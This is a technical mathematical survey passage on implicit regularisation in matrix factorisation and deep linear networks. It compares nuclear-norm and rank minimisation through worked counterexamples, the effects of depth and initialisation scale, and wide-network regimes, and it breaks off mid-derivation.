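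In the middle example, neither group has missing entries within its own rows and columns. Bai and colleagues prove that training finds the solution with the least nuclear norm for disconnected patterns of this type. For connected patterns, their evidence that training finds the lowest rank is mainly experimental, and their theorem requires a condition on the training path. They tested every pattern in a 3 × 3 matrix, and training reached the lowest rank whenever the pattern was connected. They also sampled 100 rank-one 10 × 10 matrices and revealed 19 entries of each, the number of degrees of freedom in such a matrix. The reconstruction error was small for two connected patterns and much larger for a disconnected one.

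With connected data, in this case a 4 × 4 matrix with one entry missing, the loss also fell in stages as expected, and at each plateau the model was close to the best approximation of its current rank. When the initialisation scale was large, the final matrix had rank 4. As the scale shrank, the fourth singular value kept falling, so the solution approached rank 3, the lowest possible.

### A third factor and exact low rank

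With two factors, the product is only approximately low-rank at any finite initialisation scale, because its unused singular values are small but not zero. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (Hou, Sra and Yurtsever, 2025) changes the architecture to remove them. For symmetric problems, the model is W = UDUᵀ, where D is diagonal with nonnegative entries and U has Frobenius norm at most 1. After each gradient step, the algorithm sets negative entries of D to zero and, if the norm of U exceeds 1, scales all of U back to norm 1. When some columns of U grow, this scaling shrinks the others.

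They tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 3 from 900 of its entries, using a square U. After a million steps, the new model had rank exactly 3, to numerical precision, at every initialisation scale and step size they tested. The two-factor model had a tail of small singular values, which fell off faster when training started closer to zero. With noisy data, the new model still reached an exactly low rank, though slightly above 3.

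They also reconstructed an image of a human blood cell from intensity measurements taken under 29 illumination patterns. The ideal solution to this problem is a rank-one matrix. With 20 columns in U, the new model converged to rank one and gave a clear image, whereas the two-factor reconstruction was heavily corrupted.

No theorem yet explains the exact low rank. Hou and colleagues prove that the two algorithms have the same fixed points in terms of W, so the difference must come from the path each one takes. In their matrix completion experiments, a few columns of U grew first while the others shrank to numerical zero, and further columns began to grow only after the loss had stopped improving.

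## Two small completion problems that norm minimisation gets wrong

We can tell whether training a matrix factorisation favours low nuclear norm or low rank only in problems where the two criteria lead to different matrices. Two such problems are small enough to work through by hand.

### Fifty times the least nuclear norm

Li and colleagues' counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with six observed entries, each equal to 1 or to a constant R > 1.

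| Row | Observed | Rank-two completion | Rank-one completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ?, ?, 1, R | R, 1, 1, R | 1, R, 1, R |
| 2 | ?, ?, R, ? | 1, R, R, 1 | R, R², R, R² |
| 3 | 1, R, ?, ? | 1, R, R, 1 | 1, R, 1, R |
| 4 | R, ?, ?, ? | R, 1, 1, R | R, R², R, R² |

Both completions are positive semidefinite, so their nuclear norms are the sums of their diagonal entries, 4R and 2R² + 2. For R = 100 these are 400 and 20,002. Every positive semidefinite completion satisfies W₁₁ + W₄₄ ≥ 2W₁₄ and W₂₂ + W₃₃ ≥ 2W₂₃. Since W₁₄ and W₂₃ both equal R, its nuclear norm is at least 4R.

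Gradient flow on W = UUᵀ from infinitesimal weights nevertheless reaches the rank-one completion. At W = 0 the negative gradient contains the observed entries and zeros elsewhere. Its top eigenvector has the form (x, y, x, y), so Greedy Low-Rank Learning begins with a single column of that form. Symmetry preserves the form, and the column follows

dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + y(R − xy) and dy/dt = x(R − xy).

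The only stationary points are (0, 0), (1, R) and (−1, −R). The column stays bounded and cannot return to zero, because the loss only falls, so it converges to (1, R) or (−1, −R), both of which give the rank-one completion. Since this completion fits every observation, the theorem about the first greedy round applies, and gradient flow has the same limit from any start with a positive component along the top eigenvector. The argument does not use the nuclear norm. Training first fits a single column, and a column of the form (x, y, x, y) can fit the six entries in only one way, up to sign.

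When R = 100, the weights must start extremely small to approach the limit. If W starts at αI, where α is the scale of the product, two components grow together, the first along (x, y, x, y) and the second along (y, −x, −y, x). The two largest eigenvalues of the initial negative gradient are 100.5 and 99.5, so when W reaches ordinary size, the second component is still about α^0.01 times as large as the first.

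At that point x and y are nearly equal, which makes W₁₃ much larger than its target of 1. The second component lowers W₁₃ while helping to fit the entries equal to R, so it grows relative to the first for as long as W₁₃ is too large. If the first component has to turn all the way to (1, R, 1, R) by itself, the second grows relative to it by a factor of about e^5000 during the turn. Solving for α shows that the second component stays negligible only if α is below about 10^(−218,000).

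From α = 10⁻⁶, both components remain, and training ends at a rank-two matrix with a nuclear norm of about 400. The counterexample refutes the conjecture about the limit, but for R = 100 the conjecture predicts the result of any feasible run better than the limit does. With R = 2, the second component starts at a more manageable α^0.39 times the first, but the two nuclear norms are only 8 and 10.

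### A determinant that cannot change sign

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, use a 2 × 2 matrix with off-diagonal entries 1 and lower-right entry 0, leaving only the upper-left entry, w, free. Every exact solution has determinant w · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. As |w| increases, the larger singular value grows and the smaller one shrinks.

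| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62, 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.1, 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01, 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Every Schatten-p norm or quasi-norm is smallest at w = 0, including the nuclear norm and those in the cost formula for deeper networks. Minimising any other norm also keeps w bounded, but the effective rank approaches 1 only as w goes to infinity.

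When a product of N layers is trained from a balanced start, each singular value σ of W changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/N). At depth 2 or more, the exponent is at least 1, so the relative rate stays bounded as σ shrinks, and σ cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant therefore never reaches zero and keeps its initial sign.

Suppose it starts positive. Then w · W₂₂ > W₁₂ · W₂₁ throughout training. Fitting the data sends the right side to 1 and W₂₂ to 0, which forces |w| to grow without bound. If ℓ is half the summed squared error, no entry is off by more than e = √(2ℓ), so for e below 1

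|w| > (1 − e)²/e.

This lower bound is 5.2 at a loss of 10⁻² and 69 at 10⁻⁴.

Razin and Cohen's theorem covers every depth from 2 up and every norm and quasi-norm. If the initial determinant is positive, each norm is at least a/√ℓ − b, where the constants a and b depend on the norm. The effective rank exceeds 1 by at most about 10√ℓ, and the Frobenius distance to the nearest matrix of rank at most one is at most 4.3√ℓ. A random start has a positive determinant with probability one half, at any initialisation scale, if the entries of one layer are independent and symmetric about zero. This is because flipping the signs of one row of that layer leaves its distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of the determinant. A start at a positive multiple of the identity always has a positive determinant.

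The norms go to infinity only if the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that it does for depth 2 when the product starts at αI with α at most 1. Even then, the norms grow slowly. Late in training the equations reduce to dw/dt ≈ 2/w², so w grows like (6t)^(1/3) and takes about 170,000 units of time to reach 100.

The theorem does not cover negative determinants, for which the nuclear norm can instead be minimised. For example, if the product starts at α times the matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, it remains a multiple of that matrix and converges to w = 0, the solution with the least nuclear norm. Equally small initialisations can therefore lead to either the minimum norm or a norm that grows to infinity.

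### Changing the observed values

The second problem has no rank-one solution, so it can only show training approaching low rank. Razin and Cohen remove this limitation by extending the result to other observed values. Let the off-diagonal entries be z and z′, both nonzero, and the lower-right entry δ. If the initial determinant has the same sign as zz′, every norm is at least a constant times |zz′|/(|δ| + √(2ℓ)), minus another constant. When δ = 0, the norms still diverge for any nonzero z and z′. Otherwise, the lower bound stays finite and weakens as |δ| grows.

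For example, let z = z′ = 1 and δ = 0.01. The solution w = 100 has rank one and nuclear norm 100.01, while the smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at w = 0.01. If training starts from a balanced initialisation with positive determinant, any solution it reaches must have w of at least 100, whatever the scale of the initialisation.

The first problem contains the second in its upper-right 2 × 2 block. The block's observed entries are 1, R and R, and dividing them by R = 100 gives 0.01, 1 and 1, which match the second problem except for the position of the 0.01 corner. In the symmetric 4 × 4 model, however, the block's determinant can have either sign, so nothing forces its free entry up to R². Reaching R² depends on the greedy path, and hence on an extremely small initialisation.

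Razin and Cohen acknowledge that their result does not formally refute the conjecture, because their problem need not meet its assumptions. The conjecture requires training to have a finite limit, and its symmetric form compares only positive semidefinite solutions. The unperturbed problem has no positive semidefinite solution, since such a matrix cannot have determinant −1. With δ = 0.01, positive semidefinite solutions exist, but they all have w of at least 100, and the one with w = 100 has the least nuclear norm and the lowest rank among them. The formal refutation therefore comes from the 4 × 4 example, while the 2 × 2 example rules out all norms at once in the model with separate factors.

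### Experiments with finite steps

Razin and Cohen trained networks of depth 2, 3 and 4 by gradient descent, redrawing each initialisation until its determinant had the required sign. They stopped each run when the loss reached 10⁻⁴ or after five million steps. As the loss fell, |w| rose along nearly the same curve in every run, but the runs left that curve at different points. Smaller step sizes, smaller initial weights, balanced layers and greater depth all delayed the departure. Going from depth 2 to 3 made a larger difference than going from 3 to 4.

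Finite steps explain part of this, because they unbalance the layers even from a balanced start, and the determinant can then change sign. A further theorem shows that, with an initial imbalance of size μ, the original guarantees hold at least until a time that grows like a power of log(1/μ) at depth 2 and like a power of 1/μ at greater depths, unless the norm becomes large first. Comparable guarantees therefore require exponentially smaller imbalance at depth 2 than at greater depths. The proof assumes square layers and an initial loss below that of the zero matrix.

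They also saw w grow when they changed the observed values, moved the missing entry or embedded the problem in a larger matrix. To make a d × d matrix, they added d − 2 diagonal entries of 1 and set the remaining new entries to zero. This adds d − 2 singular values fixed at 1 and leaves the argument for the other two unchanged.

### Norm, rank or path

The two examples show that norm minimisation is not a general law, but it remains a theorem in some cases, such as commuting measurements with initialisation at αI. The examples also do not apply where minimising the norm and minimising the rank give the same solution. *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (2025) recounts Candès and Recht's proof that minimising the nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix exactly from enough uniformly sampled entries, if its singular vectors are not concentrated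 on a few rows or columns. Arora and colleagues found that, with fewer observed entries, factorised models recovered low-rank matrices better than nuclear-norm minimisation did.

Razin and Cohen propose rank minimisation as a more useful description than norm minimisation. In their supporting experiments, they fitted tensors (arrays with three or four indices) as sums of products of vectors. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of products needed, and gradient descent from small weights tended to find tensors of low rank. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) later added a theoretical account of this tendency.

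Rank minimisation cannot be a general law either. Finding the lowest-rank solution is computationally hard in the worst case, and gradient descent makes only local changes. The first problem becomes a counterexample if two independent factors A and B replace U and Uᵀ. Under the definition of Bai and colleagues, the six observed entries then form two disconnected groups, which train separately. From infinitesimal random weights, each group fills its own 2 × 2 block at rank one, but the two groups' hidden-layer directions meet at a random angle. The complete matrix has rank two unless the directions lie on one line, and its nuclear norm is 20,002 at every angle. Training therefore minimises neither rank nor nuclear norm, although a rank-one solution and a solution with nuclear norm 400 both exist.

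Li and colleagues describe the path training takes instead of a final objective. In their account, training adds one component at a time and stops when the data are fitted. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) traces this dynamical view to Arora and colleagues. The view explains why the 4 × 4 problem ends at rank one without assuming that training minimises rank. It does not guarantee the lowest rank in general, since an early component can lead to a matrix that needs further components to fit the data. Its weakness is that, after the first round, the equivalence with gradient flow depends on conditions that remain unproved for general problems.

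One of these conditions fails in diagonal networks: when training arrives near a resting point, the small remaining deviation must have a lasting component along the direction of steepest growth. In a depth-2 diagonal network, a coordinate switches on when its counter of accumulated gradients reaches 1 or −1. Suppose one inactive coordinate has a counter at 0.9 that grows at speed 0.1, and another has a counter at 0.1 that grows at speed 0.5. The first needs 1 more unit of rescaled time and the second needs 1.8, so the first switches on earlier. A greedy rule would choose the second because its gradient is five times larger.

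If single weights start at α, the two coordinates have sizes of about α^0.2 and α^1.8 at that moment. As α shrinks, the second becomes a vanishing share of the deviation, so its larger gradient cannot make up for the delay. Zhao and colleagues state that greedy low-rank behaviour does not extend to diagonal networks, a finding they attribute to Pesme and Flammarion. The same thing happens in matrix factorisation when the measurements commute and W starts at αI, because the eigenvalues then follow the equations of a diagonal network. Although the greedy rule can fail in both cases, training still ends at a solution with the smallest sum of absolute values for the network and the smallest nuclear norm for the matrix.

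## Recovering a matrix from three or more factors

When training fits a matrix as a product of two factors, it adds one component at a time, but the steps separate clearly only if the initial weights are extremely small. Adding a third square factor changes how fast each singular value grows, though not which matrices the model can represent. As a result, training can find low-rank matrices from much larger initial weights.

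### The speed of each singular value

Write the product as W = Σ σ_r u_r v_rᵀ, where the singular values and vectors all change during training. Arora and colleagues isolate one singular value by multiplying dW/dt by u_rᵀ on the left and v_r on the right. The vectors u_r and v_r keep unit length, so their rates of change are orthogonal to them and drop out. The other components drop out because their singular vectors are orthogonal to u_r and v_r. This leaves

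dσ_r/dt = u_rᵀ (dW/dt) v_r.

For a balanced start, dW/dt is a sum of N terms, one for each layer. Each term contributes the same amount, −σ_r^(2−2/N) · u_rᵀ G v_r, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Therefore

dσ_r/dt = N σ_r^(2−2/N) · (−u_rᵀ G v_r).

The factor in brackets, the alignment with the gradient, measures how fast the loss falls as the component u_r v_rᵀ grows. For a given W, depth affects only the factor in front. The next table gives the speeds when the alignment is 1.

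| Depth | Speed of σ = 1 | Speed of σ = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0065 | 464 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0025 | 3,981 |

The ratio approaches 10,000 as depth grows. A small singular value can still overtake a larger one if its alignment is strong enough, so the equation alone does not guarantee a low-rank result.

The singular vectors also change. Arora and colleagues prove that, at depth 2 or more, the singular vectors can stay constant only if they diagonalise the gradient G, meaning that u_rᵀ G v_s is zero whenever r and s differ. The proof assumes that the singular values start distinct and nonzero. Earlier work had shown only the converse, that singular vectors that diagonalise the gradient stay constant. In matrix completion experiments at depth 2, the diagonal entries u_rᵀ G v_r stayed much larger than the others while W was changing.

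### A single measurement

Suppose the only data are one measurement, ⟨A, W⟩ = y, and the singular vectors have settled. The gradient is then the residual times A, so each singular value's alignment is proportional to the matching singular value of A. Arora and colleagues divide the equation for one singular value by the equation for another, which cancels the residual. Let σ₁ have the stronger alignment and σ₂ the weaker, with ratio a between 0 and 1. Integrating gives

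- depth 1: σ₂ = a σ₁ + constant
- depth 2: σ₂ = constant · σ₁^a
- depth N ≥ 3: σ₂^(−(N−2)/N) = a σ₁^(−(N−2)/N) + constant.

At depth 1, the weaker singular value grows linearly with the stronger one, σ₁, and at depth 2 it grows polynomially more slowly. At depth N ≥ 3, it levels off however large σ₁ becomes. If both singular values of the product matrix start at α, the upper limit is α/(1−a)^(N/(N−2)).

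One example is the measurement W₁₁ + 0.9W₂₂ = 1 of a 2 × 2 matrix, so a = 0.9. The layers are equal, their product starts at 10⁻⁴ times the identity, and W stays diagonal. The last column gives the time σ₁ would take to grow from 10⁻⁴ to 1 if the gradient kept its initial value.

| Depth | Final σ₁ | Final σ₂ | Growth time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.497 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.300 | 4.6 |
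| 3 | 0.969 | 0.035 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 198 |

Only the solution with σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0 has rank one. Deeper products end closer to it from the same initialisation, but they take longer to move away from zero.

### Completing a matrix from few entries

Arora and colleagues tested the effect of depth on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. They revealed a random subset of the entries and trained products of two, three and four 100 × 100 factors by gradient descent. The learning rate and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 10⁻³. Training stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps.

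When many entries were observed, every depth recovered the true matrix, and so did explicitly minimising the nuclear norm. When few were observed, depths 3 and 4 had much smaller reconstruction errors than depth 2. The factorised models also reached a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and this difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2. Results for depth 4 were indistinguishable from those for depth 3.

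Smaller learning rates made no noticeable difference. Dividing the initial standard deviation by 2 and by 4 did not visibly change the results at depth 3 or 4, but it moved the depth-2 solutions towards lower rank. Arora and colleagues suggest that depth-2 models might eventually match the deeper ones, but only with initial weights far smaller than practitioners use.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of depth, because layers initialised at the same scale give a much smaller product in a deeper model. With 100 × 100 layers and a standard deviation of 10⁻³, the initial product has a Frobenius norm of about 10⁻³ at depth 2, 10⁻⁵ at depth 3 and 10⁻⁷ at depth 4. Even when the standard deviation was reduced to a quarter of that value, the depth-2 product started at about 6 × 10⁻⁵, still larger than the original depth-3 product. Some of the deeper models' advantage could therefore come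 from their smaller initial products.

Li and colleagues removed this difference by giving the initial product the same norm at every depth. They used the 20 × 20 completion problem on which they had tested Greedy Low-Rank Learning. Models of depth 3 and 4 found low-rank solutions when the initial product had norm 10⁻³, while the depth-2 model needed a much smaller norm. The deeper models took much longer to converge, so Li and colleagues trained them with an adaptive learning rate to shorten the time spent near saddle points.

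In a further experiment, Arora and colleagues tracked the singular values during training on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix, about twice its 975 degrees of freedom, and on 10,000 film ratings from MovieLens. At depths 2 and 3, each singular value barely moved at first and then rose quickly. At depth 3, the change from slow to fast was sharper, and the final matrix had a wider gap between a few large singular values and many small ones.

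### Why commuting measurements still give the least nuclear norm

These experiments seem to conflict with Arora and colleagues' theorem that, when the measurements commute, initialising at a small multiple of the identity leads at every depth to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

The proof shows where depth drops out. In the shared eigenvectors of the measurement matrices, W stays diagonal. Let α now be the scale of one layer, so that the product starts at α^N. At depth N ≥ 3, the k-th eigenvalue of the trained W is

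α^N (1 − ν_k)^(−N/(N−2)),

where ν_k is the k-th eigenvalue of some weighted sum M of the measurement matrices. Every ν_k is below 1. As α goes to zero, an eigenvalue of W can stay away from zero only if its ν_k tends to 1, so in the limit ⟨M, W⟩ equals the sum of the eigenvalues of W.

For any other positive semidefinite solution W′, the nuclear norm is the sum of the eigenvalues, which is at least ⟨M, W′⟩ because no eigenvalue of M exceeds 1. This inner product depends only on the measurements, and W and W′ have the same measurements, so it equals ⟨M, W⟩. The nuclear norm of W′ is therefore at least that of W. The exponent N/(N−2) affects how close ν_k must be to 1 at a given α, but not the limit.

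This is compatible with the singular-value equation. In the single-measurement example, the rank-one solution also has the smallest nuclear norm. Products of every depth from 2 up approach it as α shrinks, and deeper products get close to it at larger values of α.

The two criteria can also disagree, and in that case depth does not always favour the lower rank. The measurement matrices diag(1, 0, 0.4) and diag(0, 1, 0.4), both with label 0.4, give the same equations as the three-coordinate example for diagonal networks. The rank-two solution diag(0.4, 0.4, 0) has a smaller nuclear norm than the rank-one solution diag(0, 0, 1). At W = 0, the alignments of the three eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.32. The first two therefore grow faster and fit the data before the third has grown. More depth increases their lead and makes the rank-two result clearer.

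The theorem also does not apply to the completion experiments. At most d symmetric d × d matrices can be linearly independent and commute with one another, as Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*. Recovering a rank-r matrix usually takes at least a constant times rd measurements. For a 100 × 100 matrix the limit is 100 commuting measurements, and the experiment that tracked singular values used 2,000. When the measurements do not commute, the singular vectors rotate during training, and the argument with M no longer works.

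### What remains after the first component

How much smaller a start does depth 2 need? Gissin and colleagues answered this for a target matrix with every entry known. If the target is positive semidefinite and all layers start at the same multiple of the identity, each singular value obeys

dσ/dt = σ^(2−2/N) (μ − σ),

where μ is its target and the time unit absorbs the factor N. This is the equation of their diagonal model. Their thresholds for learning one coordinate before the next, exponentially small at depth 2 but only polynomially small at depth 3 or more, therefore carry over to singular values.

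Li and colleagues extended the comparison to problems with missing entries, using a deep version of Greedy Low-Rank Learning. As with two factors, each round starts along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient. The deep version adds a small multiple of this vector to the first and last layers and a small new diagonal entry to every layer between them. Gradient descent then adjusts all the layers.

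Let the product start at αI, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of the negative gradient at W = 0. The theorem for depth N ≥ 3 requires μ₁ to be positive, unique and at least as large as every other eigenvalue in absolute value. After a wait of about

α^(−(1−2/N)) / ((N−2) μ₁),

gradient flow follows the first round of the algorithm, and every eigenvalue of W except the largest is at most of order α. If the first round ends at the best matrix of rank one, and a further regularity condition holds, the path comes within order α of that matrix.

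At depth 2, the unwanted part is of order α^(1−μ₂/μ₁). Ignoring constants, this is about 0.4 for μ₂/μ₁ = 0.9 and α = 10⁻⁴, compared with 0.0001 at depth 3 or more.

The reason is the same as in diagonal networks. At depth 2, small singular values grow exponentially, so while the first grows from α to 1, the second grows by a factor of α^(−μ₂/μ₁). At depth 3 or more, the second is still only a fixed multiple of α when the first reaches order 1.

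That multiple can be large. In the single-measurement example with the same values, μ₂/μ₁ = 0.9 and α = 10⁻⁴, it is 1/(1 − 0.9)³ = 1,000, which removes much of the advantage of greater depth. The unwanted singular value ends at 0.30 at depth 2 and 0.035 at depth 3. With α = 10⁻⁷, it ends at 0.17 at depth 2 and 0.00009 at depth 3.

The gap should widen when the solution needs several components. At depth 2, each round raises the unwanted part to a power below 1. If the power is ½ each time, an initial 10⁻⁴ becomes 0.01, then 0.1, then about 0.3. Li and colleagues conjecture that at depth 3 or more each round only multiplies the unwanted part by a constant, but they prove this only for the first round. In their experiments on rank-3 matrices, gradient descent passed much closer to the algorithm's resting points at depths 3 and 4 than at depth 2.

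The theorem for deeper products also assumes initialisation at a multiple of the identity, which is more restrictive than the assumption for two factors. Unequal starts matter more as depth increases, as they do in diagonal networks. Li and colleagues saw a related effect in matrix completion. When the initial product had norm 10⁻⁷ and the depth was above 2, the sudden drops in the loss came at very different times for different random starts.

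### Beyond depth three

Going from depth 2 to depth 3 changes the power of α in the unwanted part to 1, and further layers reduce only the constant. In the single-measurement problem with a = 0.9, the constant is 1,000 at depth 3, 100 at depth 4, 18 at depth 10 and 10 in the limit of infinite depth. With a = 0.5, it falls from 8 at depth 3 to 2 in the same limit.

Gissin and colleagues' condition has the same exponent, N/(N−2), so it follows the same pattern. The next table extends the earlier example, in which the targets are 1.1 and 1 and the first must be 90% learned before the second is 10% learned.

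| Depth | Largest initial product |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 3 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Infinite | 7 × 10⁻³ |

The third layer relaxes the requirement by 16 orders of magnitude, and all further layers together by about two.

Li and colleagues also show that the equation for the product has a limit at infinite depth, provided that the learning rate times the depth stays fixed. In that limit, the component of the gradient along u_r v_sᵀ has the multiplier

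(σ_r² − σ_s²) / (log σ_r² − log σ_s²),

which becomes σ_r² when r = s. When they simulated the equation from the same initial product, the training curves for depths 1, 2 and 4 differed greatly, but those for depths of 16 and above were almost the same.

One of their bounds seems to favour shallower products. At a fixed time after the wait, the distance between gradient flow and the greedy algorithm's path is at most of order α^(4/(N(N+2))), where the exponent is 0.27 at depth 3 and 0.03 at depth 10. But this distance includes differences within the set of rank-one matrices, such as one path running slightly ahead of the other, so it can be large while the unwanted singular values are still of order α.

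### Finite steps

Gradient descent takes finite steps, and the stable step size shrinks with depth. Gissin and colleagues proved for depth 2 that finite steps leave the initialisation requirement exponential. Chou and colleagues analysed every depth for a symmetric target with all entries known, where each layer starts at αI. In the eigenvectors of the target, all the layers stay diagonal and equal. Each diagonal entry d follows

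d ← d − η d^(N−1) (d^N − λ),

where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the target and η is the step size. They prove convergence if

η < 1 / ((3N−2) M^(2N−2)),

where M is the larger of α and the N-th root of the target's largest absolute eigenvalue. For a largest eigenvalue of 10 and small α, the bound is 0.025 at depth 2, 0.0066 at depth 3 and 0.0006 at depth 10. Up to a constant factor, convergence requires a bound of this form.

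For N ≥ 3, a positive eigenvalue λ takes about 1/(η(N−2)λα^(N−2)) steps to appear, and then converges quickly. With N = 3, α = 0.1, η = 0.001 and target eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, the three take roughly 1,000, 2,000 and 10,000 steps to appear. The product therefore stays close to rank two for several thousand steps.

From this start, W cannot recover the target's negative eigenvalues. The layers stay equal and their entries cannot cross zero, so training drives the corresponding entries of W to zero. Chou and colleagues show that W can recover these eigenvalues if one layer starts at a slightly smaller multiple of the identity. While the product shrinks, that layer's entry crosses zero and stays negative. The other layers' entries remain positive, so the product can then grow towards its negative target. Rounding errors can have the same effect in practice, so Chou and colleagues regard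 the missing eigenvalues as an artefact of exactly equal layers.

They measure progress with a different definition of effective rank, the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. A 200 × 200 product initialised at a multiple of the identity starts with effective rank 200. In an experiment at depth 2 with target eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the effective rank fell to 1 and then rose through plateaus at 1.5 and 1.6, which are the effective ranks of the target's best rank-two and rank-three approximations.

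### Noise in the target

In May 2026, Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, asked when these plateaus survive noise. They first worked out when a plateau exists without noise. A plateau at rank L begins when training has learned the L-th eigenvalue and ends when the next one becomes noticeable. At depth 2, the next eigenvalue, λ_{L+1}, reaches a small fraction ε of its final value after about

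log(ελ_{L+1}/α²) / (2ηλ_{L+1})

steps, where α is the scale of one layer. If there is any gap between the two eigenvalues, a small enough α followed by a small enough η leaves a plateau between these times.

The explicit thresholds Wang and Chou give for α and η have one sign reversed. For target eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and tolerances of 1%, the thresholds allow α = 0.01 and η = 0.001, but with these values their formulas put the start of the plateau at step 2,890, after its end at step 2,310. The qualitative conclusion still holds once the sign is corrected. With α = η = 10⁻⁴, the same formulas guarantee an effective rank within about 0.02 of 1.5 from step 49,700 to step 69,100.

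Wang and Chou then add a symmetric matrix E of Gaussian noise to the target. Training to convergence fits the noisy matrix, except for its negative eigenvalues, so any benefit depends on stopping during the plateau. The noise moves each eigenvalue of the target by at most the largest singular value of E. They prove that, if the noise is small enough, there is still a plateau where the effective rank stays close to that of the best rank-L approximation of the clean target.

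In the worst case, noise lowers the L-th eigenvalue and raises the next, so the plateau starts later and ends earlier. If the largest singular value of E is 0.1, the guaranteed interval in the example becomes 50,300 to 63,300 steps. If it is 0.5, the formulas no longer guarantee any interval. For a 200 × 200 matrix, these two values correspond to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0035 and 0.018 per entry.

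## Wide networks started from random weights

Most theorems about deep linear networks assume a balanced initialisation, often a multiple of the identity. In practice, each weight usually starts as an independent draw from a zero-mean Gaussian, which does not give balanced layers.

In a two-layer network with h hidden units and random weights of variance σ², the squares of the h weights attached to each input add up to about hσ², and so do those for each output. The imbalance W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ therefore has eigenvalues near hσ² and −hσ². Each entry of the product W₂W₁ is a sum of h terms with random signs, so its typical size is σ²√h. When h is large, the product can therefore be small even though the layers are far from balanced. For example, with 10,000 hidden units and variance 1/10,000, the imbalance has eigenvalues near 1 and −1, while the entries of the product are about 0.01.

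### Variance thresholds

The quantity hσ² also determines how fast the product can change. The gradient for each layer contains the product of all the other layers, and each of the N − 1 hidden layers contributes a factor of hσ² to the square of that product. The initial tangent kernel is therefore close to N(hσ²)^(N−1) times the identity.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) write the variance of the initial weights as σ² = h^(−γ), where h is the width, so that hσ² = h^(1−γ). They keep the input and output dimensions fixed, let the width grow, and prove results on how far the initial weights are from the nearest global minimum and the nearest saddle point.

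| Variance exponent | Distance to a global minimum | Distance to a saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/N ≤ γ < 1 | h^(−(1−γ)(N−1)/2) | h^((1−γ)/2) |
| γ = 1 | Constant | Constant |
| γ > 1 | Constant | h^(−(γ−1)/2) |

When γ is below 1 − 1/N, the entries of the initial product grow without bound as the network widens. When γ is between 1 − 1/N and 1, the kernel is large, and the weights only have to move by about one over the square root of the kernel to change the product by a fixed amount. This is the distance to the nearest minimum. The distance to the nearest saddle is the norm of the first and last layers, because setting both to zero gives a saddle point. With four layers of width 1,000, and ignoring constants, the nearest minimum is at distance 0.07 and the nearest saddle at 2.4 for γ = ¾. For γ = 2, the minimum is at distance 1 and the saddle at 0.03.

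For γ below 1, earlier work had shown that the kernel stays fixed during training as the width goes to infinity. The product then follows the same path as an ordinary linear model, but at a different speed, so depth adds no preference for low rank. For γ above 1, Jacot and colleagues conjecture that training resembles the limit in which the width is fixed and the variance goes to zero.

Jacot and colleagues prove part of what happens as the initial weights shrink toward zero. If the gradient at the zero matrix has a unique largest singular value, gradient flow first stays near the origin and then follows the path of a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. They prove that this happens with probability 1 up to depth 3, but only with probability at least ½ for deeper networks, because they cannot rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a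 saddle connected to it. They conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth.

The rest of the saddle-to-saddle path, on which the rank keeps rising until the data are fitted, is also a conjecture. Gradient flow might approach the first rank-one saddle from an unusual direction and so not leave by the fastest escape route. At depth 3 or more, the loss also has a different local shape at that saddle than at the origin, so the proof for the first escape does not apply.

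This theorem does not require a balanced start, unlike the theorem of Li and colleagues for deeper products. The limiting path is still balanced, because it begins at the origin, where all the layers are zero, and gradient flow conserves the imbalance. This is the main justification for modelling small random starts as balanced.

In one experiment, Jacot and colleagues trained networks to complete a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. With γ below 1, the solutions had almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than a matrix of zeros would. With γ above 1, the test error approached zero. This transition was sharper in wider networks, but with γ above 1, wider networks took longer to leave each saddle.

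These thresholds assume a target matrix of fixed size. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) let the target grow too, using a p × p identity matrix as the example. For two independent factors, the regimes meet where p, h and 1/σ² grow in proportion. If the initial weights are much larger than under this scaling, the target is negligible beside the initial product, and the network shrinks towards zero for most of training.

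They also find that a symmetric factorisation UUᵀ has no kernel regime. In a wide model, the initial product is close to hσ² times the identity, so weights large enough to keep the kernel fixed would also make that product much larger than the target.

### One output and the Euclidean norm

Regression with one output has a simpler answer. For a balanced start, the first layer has rank one, and its rows are multiples of the vector

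q = ‖w‖^(1/N) · w/‖w‖,

where w is the product of all the layers. The equation for w with one output gives

dq/dt = −‖w‖^(1−1/N) · g,

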